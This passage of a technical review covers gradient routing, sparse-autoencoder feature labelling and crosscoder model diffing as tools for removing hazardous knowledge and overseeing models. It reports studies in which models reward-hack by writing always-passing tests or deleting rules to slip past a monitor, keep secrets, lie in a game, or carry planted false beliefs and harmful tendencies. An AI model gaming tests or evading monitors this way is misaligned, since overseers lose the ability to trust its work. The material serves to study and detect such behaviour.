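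Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on text $x$. The mask $m(x)$ contains a 1 for each weight that this text may update and a 0 for every other weight. To confine virology knowledge, a developer reserves some neurons, lets texts labelled as virology update only those neurons, and deletes the neurons after training.

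Data filtering, which leaves the virology texts out of training, is simpler than gradient routing. But labels are never complete, and a filtered model learns from every virology text they miss. Gradient routing can limit the effect of these missed texts through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose the right prediction on a virology text needs a total signal of 1, and the reserved neurons have already learned to supply 0.9. An unlabelled virology text then leaves an error of only 0.1. If the reserved and general neurons learn equally from it, the general neurons learn 0.05, which is all that remains after the reserved neurons are deleted. A filtered model has no reserved neurons, so its general neurons could learn the full signal.

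Cloud and colleagues tried routed training on a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on general text, and afterwards on two biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. The loss on biology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. This suggests that the neurons held knowledge specific to biology, but that the model also relied on them for general text.

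### Cost and leakage

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced that dependence by training the general weights to work alone. Their method treats each text in one of three ways:

- If the text has a label for the unwanted subject, only the reserved weights learn from it.
- If the text has a label for some other subject, the reserved weights are off.
- If the label is uncertain, the whole network runs and learns as usual.

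They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and aimed to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. At any given level of general ability, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained on filtered text, including one whose filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

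The removal was also hard to reverse. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, their own model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps, or 92 million biology tokens, to match a model that had never lost its biology knowledge. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 50 steps.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes into the general weights by trying to remove Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, about 0.007, is what the researchers call leakage. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled,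 and it was lower in larger models. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition.

Spanish is an easy case because it has many words that English lacks. Attack code and defensive code have far more in common, so low leakage between Spanish and English is weak evidence that leakage between the two kinds of code would also be low.

### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model with 800 million parameters four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modules sit beside a large core MLP in every layer. The design resembles a mixture of experts without a router, since each text's label determines which module runs and learns during training. After training, the developer chooses which modules each customer gets. Because each of the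 four modules can be kept or removed, a single training run provides 16 combinations, whereas filtering the training data requires a separate run for each. For the five versions compared in the paper, filtering took five times as much training.

They score a model by the share of an ordinary model's training that gives the same loss, much as Bushnaq and colleagues do. With labels on only half the data, the removed subjects scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A score of 0.60 is still far from zero, but even perfect filtering leaves a small model with much of its ability to predict specialised text, because that text is mostly ordinary language. The remaining ability shrank as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each.

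When every text had a label, a simpler method did about as well. In that method, the developer trains a model without the sensitive subjects and then trains a small add-on for each one. Unlike the built-in modules, the add-ons interfered with each other when several were active at once.

The modules don't isolate everything the model learns about their subjects. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core also learned from about half the batches of specialised text. Raising this share improves the model's skill in the subject but makes the skill harder to remove. The cybersecurity module also learned from research papers on the whole field, so removing it would take away help for defenders as well as attackers. Narrower labels might separate the two, but Roland and colleagues warn that separating them may be impossible if the skills overlap enough.

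### Confining a behaviour

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. They trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles for which it writes both a solution and the test that checks it. The model can cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting one of the rules from the test, or swapping in an easier puzzle. Their monitor detected only tests that always pass.

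When the researchers penalised the attempts that the monitor flagged, the model learned to delete a rule instead, and did so in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, they left the reward unchanged and let flagged attempts update only a removable add-on. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts with the add-on in place and almost never without it. On a version of the puzzles that doesn't allow cheating, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. Without the routing, removing an add-on still left the cheating rate at about 22%.

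This doesn't show that the add-on would capture cheating that the monitor misses. That kind of cheating never developed during the run, probably because the model already had a working way to cheat. Ward and colleagues saw undetected cheating develop in some of six toy tasks with a much smaller model, and removing the add-on suppressed it. But in those tasks they also used some penalties while training the version without the add-on.

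They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work, half of which contained cheating, and labelled a fifth of the cheating. Without the add-on, the model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30% of them under the same prompt. Removing the add-on therefore reduced cheating more than never training on it did. This was a single training run, and an overseer would want to know what else had changed.

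It is also unclear why the method works on unlabelled data. Shilov and colleagues found that training on Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights even with the masks off, as absorption predicts, but Ward and colleagues found no strong separation of this kind in their toy tasks. They also warn that useful skills can end up in the removable part and disappear with it, so a developer has to test the remaining model on ordinary work as well as on the unwanted behaviour.

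All of these methods require developers to decide before or during training what to confine. A subsystem that nobody anticipated gets no module of its own, so developers still have to search for it. When developers do anticipate a function, they know in advance where most of the relevant weights should be, so these models are also useful for testing the search tools.

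## Naming the parts and checking the names

Weights that a developer reserves for virology before training already have a name, but researchers have to name the parts they find by searching. An SAE produces a numbered list of features, often tens of thousands long, so researchers usually have language models write and test the labels.

### How a feature gets its label

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text and record how active a feature is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. They take the 20 fragments with the strongest activity and show five of them to GPT-4, which generates a description. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the activity at each token of ten other fragments, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted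 and actual activity.

Researchers call this kind of scoring "simulation." Two simpler methods use yes-or-no questions. In detection, the second model decides whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

The choice of examples matters as much as the question. The protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each description on up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quartile of activity, so that it also reflects weak activations. The test excerpts come from different articles. They include random excerpts where the feature is inactive, and harder ones where a feature with a similar direction is active instead. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's.

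Here is an invented example. A language model has labelled a feature "mentions of malware", and a second model uses the label to predict whether the feature is active in 150 new excerpts:

| Prediction from the label | Feature active | Feature inactive, random text | Feature inactive, similar feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 45 | 2 | 30 |
| Inactive | 5 | 48 | 20 |

Precision is the share of "active" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of active excerpts that the predictions catch. F1 combines them:

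$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With the random excerpts as the inactive cases, precision is 45/47 = 0.96, recall is 45/50 = 0.90 and F1 is 0.93. With the harder excerpts, precision falls to 45/75 = 0.60 and F1 to 0.72. The feature actually responds to ransomware, while the harder excerpts mention spyware and viruses. Random text seldom mentions malware, so it can't show that the label is too broad. An overseer who used this feature as a malware alarm would miss the 30 excerpts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

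The last step is to change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes as the label implies. An SAE never reproduces the activations perfectly, so if researchers replace the activations $h$ with an edited reconstruction, they change the feature and remove the reconstruction error at the same time. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the error in place:

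$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $z$ holds the original feature strengths and $z'$ the edited ones. They also recommend comparing the result with that of an equally large edit elsewhere, because any large change to the activations may affect the output.

### How a label can score well and still mislead

People find patterns easily in a feature's strongest examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators looked at sets of sentences that scored highest along different directions. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of random groups of sentences.

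A plausible label can also be wrong. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, labelled one feature as responding to third-person singular verbs. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and text written to fit the published label didn't activate it. Testing a label on new text written to fit it takes little effort and would catch many such mistakes.

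The scoring data can give away the answers too. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had cropped the active examples around the token with the strongest activity, so that token was nearly always in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels and 0.5 for guessing.

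Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Under a less favourable assumption about their positions, the rule still scored 0.880. There is little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a high score on these tests is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label does better. Chen recommends reporting the two scores together and checking that shuffled labels score badly. On text cropped at random points, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 using the right labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones, so the labels did contain information.

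A single feature's score also depends heavily on which examples are in the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly with different random draws of examples. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. The result was 0.18 for detection on one model and 0.07 on the other, and slightly below zero for simulation on both. For both methods, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as random picks would. Average scores were much steadier, so an average over a whole SAE may be informative even when a single feature's score isn't. However, an alarm usually relies on one feature or a few.

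A label that predicts its feature well may also describe many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that 82.1% of the features in a large set labelled by human experts had a label that collided with another feature's. The paper proposes scoring labels by how well they distinguish one feature from another. In the malware example, this would favour "ransomware" over "malware", which also fits the neighbouring features.

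Bad labels can then spread into other research. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features and graded them against existing automatic labels. In a sample of 100 low-graded cases, poor reference labels accounted for 43.5% of the low grades, and clear mistakes by the trained models accounted for 27%.

### Triggers, effects and purposes

All of these scores measure what activates a feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a description can predict activity on new text without giving any information about the feature's causal role. A feature that responds to "ransomware" might make "decrypt" more likely, or it might not affect the next word.

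*From Input to Output* (2026) proposes scoring a feature's trigger and its effect separately. The input score tests whether the feature activates on text that fits the description and stays inactive on similar text just outside it. The output score tests whether a second description matches the words that become more likely when researchers intervene on the feature. A language model also rates, from 1 to 5, how well a proposed function connects the trigger and the effect.

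A name can suggest a purpose that neither score shows. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, report 112 "deception features" in Qwen3-4B. In their test, the system prompt contains a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, and the user asks for the word. They count the model as deceptive if it withholds the word. To find the features, they started from words such as "private" and "hidden" and kept the features that could flip the model's response.

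Turning down the ten most common features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Turning them up made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the name.

The settings may explain this. Turning a feature up multiplied its strength by 6, and turning it down multiplied it by −4, although these strengths are normally zero or higher. Changes that large may partly disrupt the model instead of making it more or less secretive. The features do seem to affect whether the model keeps a secret, but it was following an instruction to keep one. "Active on instructions to keep something secret" would be a safer label than "deception", and it wouldn't lead an overseer to think the model had a deceptive goal.

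*The Secret Agenda* (2025) found the opposite problem in a game where models lied. Features automatically labelled with terms such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the deceptive examples, so an alarm built from features chosen by name alone would have missed most of the lies. A feature labelled as secrecy in interactions, however, was reliably active. The deception labels may still be accurate if those features respond to text about deception, since a model can lie without writing about lying.

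### When features split or go missing

Features can change as well as their labels, because they depend on how researchers train the SAE. If researchers give it a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank" that becomes separate features for investment banks and river banks.

That split is useful, but splitting doesn't always reveal something about the model. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a better combination of accuracy and sparsity than the best dictionary of two. An SAE can therefore score better by splitting features even if the data contain no finer structure.

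Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a specific feature also represents part of what a general feature represents, so the general feature is inactive where it should be active. Suppose 100 tokens begin with S, and ten of them are the word "short", which also has its own feature. If every active feature has strength 1 and the SAE uses both features on "short", the sparsity penalty is 90 + 20 = 110. If the SAE instead builds the S direction into the "short" feature and leaves the general S feature off for that word, the reconstruction is just as accurate and the penalty falls to 100.

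In general, if the "short" feature absorbs a share $\delta$ of the S direction, the penalty on each "short" token is $2 - \delta$. This assumes the "short" direction can grow longer as it absorbs more. If all directions must have the same length, the fully combined feature needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, and the total is about 104, which is still below 110. This works even when the two original directions are at right angles, so it doesn't require superposition.

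Shi and colleagues report a very similar case in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature detects words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. When researchers removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter, measured in raw scores, fell by more than 6 points. Removing any other feature changed that preference by less than 0.5 points.

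To measure absorption across a whole SAE, researchers train a probe to recognise each first letter and find the features that best detect it. They then count the cases where those features fail to detect the letter, as *Tree SAE* (2026) explains. They treat a feature as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score for a letter by more than 0.03.

Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. In *C²R* (2026), a standard SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a rate of 0.20, and an extra training term reduced it to 0.06 without worsening reconstruction. Splitting was less common. The standard SAE needed an average of 1.12 features per letter, or about 29 for all 26 letters.

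These rates come from spelling, where the right answer is obvious, and may not apply to concepts like deception. If an overseer monitors a general "malware" feature, absorption could leave that feature inactive on the best-known malware, because those names are common enough to have their own features.

### Different features from different random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

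Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction within about 45 degrees of it (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features appeared in either nearly all of the SAEs or almost none.

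Feature stability also depends on how many features an SAE may use per token. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 features per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. The paper also predicts stability using six statistics from a single SAE. These ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, which could spare an overseer from training many SAEs.

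These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on what counts as the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. By their measure of shared activity, if a feature splits into $n$ equally strong parts that are never active together, each part has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the original, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.5 for four. With a cutoff of 0.7, a feature would count as found again if it split in two but as lost if it split in four, even though the new SAE covers all of its activity in both cases.

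### Is any set of features the natural one?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Work by Leask and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, supports this view. Leask and colleagues argued that natural units should be complete and impossible to break down further. When they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, the error fell by about 10%, so the smaller one was incomplete. To test whether features could be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four simpler directions for each.

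But the second result only shows that one can describe the directions in simpler terms. Leask and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the simpler directions. They also found that 94% of the features in one small SAE had a close match in another trained with a different seed, so instability isn't inevitable.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer another reply. In their SAEs, the stable features contributed most to reconstructing activity and predicting the next token. Removing them did much more harm to both than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, punctuation and similar details. Their individual directions changed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. The model could therefore have a stable structure that each SAE divides differently, just as two people can draw different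 axes on the same map.

This is good evidence that unstable features aren't pure noise, but the shared subspace is far too large for an overseer to name or remove as one part. Its effective size is about 60% of all the dimensions at that point in the model. The stable features are better candidates, but their stability also depends on the SAE's settings, and almost none are stable at 256 features per token.

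Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Shi and colleagues describe models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE may split a curve like this into many features, each covering a short stretch, so a label for one feature would not describe the whole curve. In that case, it is better to label the features as a group. A competing explanation is that the circle itself arises from compressing simpler features.

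Joshi and colleagues suggest that what anyone can identify depends on the tests available. For example, two sets of features may explain the same activity equally well until someone finds an intervention that distinguishes them. An overseer doesn't have to settle which set is natural, because it matters more that another team can find a part with the same trigger and effect, even if their SAE represents it with three features instead of one.

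### What to write down about a part

Other teams can only repeat a result if they know how the first team got it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether circuit searches could provide the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where GPT-2 small should answer "Anna". Mahale ran the search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all based on published work, and turned the circuits into standard statements about how the model works. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. A record that names only the method would leave out the settings, which produced much of the result.

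*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) identifies each feature by the model, the source of the SAE and the feature's number, and treats the label only as a reading aid. van der Ben and colleagues add that researchers should report the texts they used, how they chose examples, how many times they drew them, which model wrote the label, and how stable the score was. A record for the invented ransomware feature could look like this:

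| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Residual stream after layer 14, feature 20,417 |
| Method and version | SAE version 2 with 65,536 features, seed 1; similar features in 4 of 5 other seeds |
| Trigger | English text that mentions ransomware |
| Effect | Removing it makes "ransom" and "decrypt" less likely; no measured change in coding ability |
| Score | Average F1 of 0.88 over five draws, from 0.84 to 0.91, with harder inactive examples |
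| Known exceptions | Inactive on "WannaCry", which has its own feature; active on some kidnapping stories |
| Checkpoint | Version 3.1 of the model, saved on 14 October 2026 |

The trigger and effect need separate entries because they are tested differently. In this case, a developer who read the effect entry would not delete the feature in the hope of removing the model's ability to write ransomware. A monitoring team that read the exceptions would know to add the "WannaCry" feature to its alarm. The trigger, effect and score apply only to one checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training, until someone repeats the tests on a later one.

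## Following parts through training and between model versions

To repeat those tests on a later checkpoint, a developer first has to find the part again. An SAE feature's number doesn't help, because feature 20,417 in an SAE for the old checkpoint has no connection with feature 20,417 in an SAE for the new one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that matching features by similarity is error-prone, because SAEs with different random seeds learn partly different features even on an unchanged model. A feature that seems to have disappeared may just be one the second SAE didn't learn.

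A skill can also persist while the part behind it changes. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learn modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks first memorise the training examples, but much later a general method takes over and the memorising machinery disappears. Accuracy on the training examples is high before and after, so a test on those examples would not detect the replacement.

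Even a feature that survives may change direction while still responding to much the same tokens. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of two small open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They paired features from neighbouring checkpoints if their activity over 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. About 50 features in each model kept a match through most of training. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, these features already responded to much the same tokens as they would at the end, but their directions barely resembled the final ones.

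Part of that contrast comes from the method, since pairing features by their activity selects those whose triggers change little. But a second experiment shows that the change of direction matters. When the researchers gave the smaller model's final features their early directions, the prediction loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). An overseer who had saved only the early direction of such a feature could no longer use it.

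### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint $c$ and collects the activations $x_c$ at the same layer and token. In the version that Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use, the crosscoder computes

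$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^c f + b_{\text{dec}}^c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ holds one strength per feature, and all checkpoints share it. Each checkpoint has its own decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^c$, and column $i$ of that decoder, $d_i^c$, is the direction of feature $i$ in that checkpoint. Training minimises

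$$\sum_c \|x_c - \hat{x}_c\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i^c\|_2$$

which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features in proportion to the length, or norm, of their directions. If a checkpoint has no use for a feature, the penalty pushes that feature's norm there towards zero. With two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm measures how far a feature belongs to the new one:

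$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|_2}{\|d_i^{\text{old}}\|_2 + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|_2}$$

Here are four invented features:

| Feature | Old norm | New norm | $R_i$ | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Refusal of attack code | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.96 | not meaningful |
| Forum slang | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | not meaningful |
| Ransomware | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

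Based on the norms, the malware feature is shared, the refusal feature is almost exclusive to the new checkpoint, and the slang feature has almost vanished. The ransomware feature also counts as shared because $R_i$ compares only lengths, but the feature's direction has turned by about 84 degrees. A monitor that still read the old direction would pick up only about a tenth of the signal. Developers should therefore report the cosine as well as the norms.

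The shared list $f$ also has a drawback, because it gives every feature the same trigger at every checkpoint. If the model's malware feature gradually narrowed to ransomware, the crosscoder would have to represent the change as one feature fading while another grows. *Learning to Read Out* loosens this constraint by adding a gate for each checkpoint, so a feature can be active on a token at one checkpoint and inactive on the same token at another.

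### What emerged, persisted and merged

The norms cover every feature in the dictionary, whether or not it matters for a given task. Bayazit and colleagues wanted to follow the features behind subject-verb agreement, so they also measured effects. A feature's indirect effect at a checkpoint is the change in the model's preference for the wrong verb form over the right one when the feature's strength drops to zero. They estimated it from gradients and then calculated each checkpoint's share, the relative indirect effect:

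$$\text{RelIE}_{i,c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{i,c'}|}$$

If removing a feature shifts the preference by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, its shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The shares use absolute values, which hide the direction of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks the same as one that helps equally at both.

The researchers studied three models with about a billion parameters each, and chose checkpoints where accuracy or middle-layer activity changed sharply. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between the first and the third. One crosscoder covered the last three checkpoints, and its features included these:

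| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Early in training, the model relied more on particular word fragments, and later more on grammatical classes. New features kept appearing after 4 billion tokens even though accuracy had levelled off, so an accuracy benchmark would not have shown these changes.

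The "man" feature seems to drop out and return, but three checkpoints and an estimated effect are thin evidence for that. Ablating the feature at checkpoints in between, instead of estimating the effect, would show whether the model stopped using it.

The evidence for merging comes from BLOOM, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, its punctuation features already covered several languages, but its main-verb detector, for example, worked only in English. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for agreement in each language. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had fallen slightly at 55 billion tokens but was much higher at 341 billion, and accuracy was similar at both points. The features Hindi shared with the other languages were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

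The researchers describe language-specific features as merging into multilingual ones. They observed that language-specific features became less important and multilingual ones more important, which could also happen if the model learned a multilingual feature separately and stopped using the old ones. The results cover one middle layer per model, and people named the features by reading the texts that activated them most.

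### Differences that the training method creates

A feature that looks new may already have been in the old model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and traced two such errors to the penalty on norms.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 0.2 in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model, and $\lambda = 0.4$. For a true strength $a$, the crosscoder chooses the norm $n$ that minimises $(a-n)^2 + 0.4n$, which is $a - 0.2$, or zero if that is negative. The learned norms are therefore 0 and 0.3. This makes the relative norm 1 instead of 0.71, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

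In the other error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models. A single shared feature with norm 1 in both models has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with norm 1, have the same total penalty. The objective therefore does not favour the correct description, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

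Their check, latent scaling, takes the direction $d$ of a supposedly new feature and finds the multiple $\beta$ of it that best explains each model's activations. In the shrinkage example, $\beta$ is 0.2/0.3 for the base model and 0.5/0.3 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.4, which correctly shows that the feature is 40% as strong in the base model. A ratio near 0 is evidence of a real difference. The researchers can also calculate the ratio separately for the parts of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and misses. After shrinkage, the feature turns up in the missed part, and after decoupling, in the reconstruction.

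The crosscoder trained with the norm penalty appeared to have 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them failed at least one of these checks. The researchers then trained another crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and limits active features to an average of 100 per token. A duplicated pair counts as two features towards that limit, while a single shared feature counts as one. The new crosscoder's chat-only features showed hardly any sign of either error and included features for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal. Later studies such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) use BatchTopK for this reason. Shi and colleagues note that an apparent difference between models can still come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

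### Retraining the same dictionary

In stage-wise diffing, a researcher takes an SAE for the old model, continues training it on the new model's activations, and compares each feature before and after. Feature 500 in the new dictionary started as feature 500 in the old one, so the numbers should still correspond. Unlike a crosscoder, the method doesn't use one shared list of feature strengths for both models, so a feature's trigger can change along with its direction. The method needs activation vectors of the same length in both models, so it suits an update better than a new architecture.

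In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used it to find out what changes when a language model learns to process images. For three families of models, they kept the quarter of features whose directions had turned most, then discarded those that were inactive on image questions, which left between 5% and 20% of all features. They narrowed these down to features for particular tasks, such as judging where objects are. Removing one of the leading spatial features lowered accuracy on related questions by an average of 10 to 15 points, depending on the model, and changed accuracy on general image questions by at most 1.5 points. They chose the related questions from those that activated the feature most, so the average drop over all spatial questions would probably be smaller.

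If the quarter of features that turned most are counted as "changed", some features will always qualify, even after an update that does nothing. Training the SAE for longer can also turn its features when the model stays the same. A developer could measure this effect by continuing to train the SAE on the old model's activations, then count only features that turn further after the update than in this control. Batra and colleagues did check that features with the same number still corresponded, by searching the whole dictionary for better matches.

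### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK can miss the change when a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow subject, even if that change has a large effect on behaviour. It keeps active only the features that improve reconstruction most, which usually represent something common to both models, and the change may be too small to be included.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve room for such changes. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and 80% for the rest, and add a loss for the difference $\Delta$ between the fine-tuned and base activations:

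$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \|\Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\|_2^2$$

Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the non-shared features, so shared features can't absorb the difference. The researchers also have both models answer general prompts and run each answer through both models, because fine-tuning is most likely to show in the answers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) examines the more direct option of training an SAE on the differences themselves.

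Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with a known peculiarity from fine-tuning, such as a false belief, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms and steered the model with them. In all ten models, at least one of these features controlled the peculiarity. One model's false belief was that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. Adding the controlling feature's direction made the original model agree with this claim too. The effect was weakest in a model that had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers.

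An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six of the ten models, and two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each, although the paper's text lists five successes for one of them. The failures are misses, though the paper calls them false positives. False positives in the usual sense also occurred, since in most cases only the top-ranked of the three features had any effect. Steering with each candidate is enough to rule them out.

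The researchers also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour. This shows that the method doesn't produce false differences when the models are identical, but it is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on every text. An overseer usually has to find one harmful change among many harmless ones. Comparing two models fine-tuned on different harmless data would be a harder control.

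### Models with different architectures

A replacement model may differ in architecture, activation length and how it divides text into tokens. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare such models with a dedicated feature crosscoder. It divides its dictionary into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features, and fixes the norm of each exclusive feature at zero in the other model. They align the two sets of tokens before training the crosscoder.

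They first tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially with a small dictionary, but it usually produced more false positives. Some false positives were shared concepts in the wrong section, and others matched no concept.

In real models, no one knows in advance which features are exclusive to one model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a feature's direction, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features received the maximum exclusivity score of 5 more often than a standard crosscoder's most extreme features did. However, a feature could also get a 5 because the linear map translated it badly.

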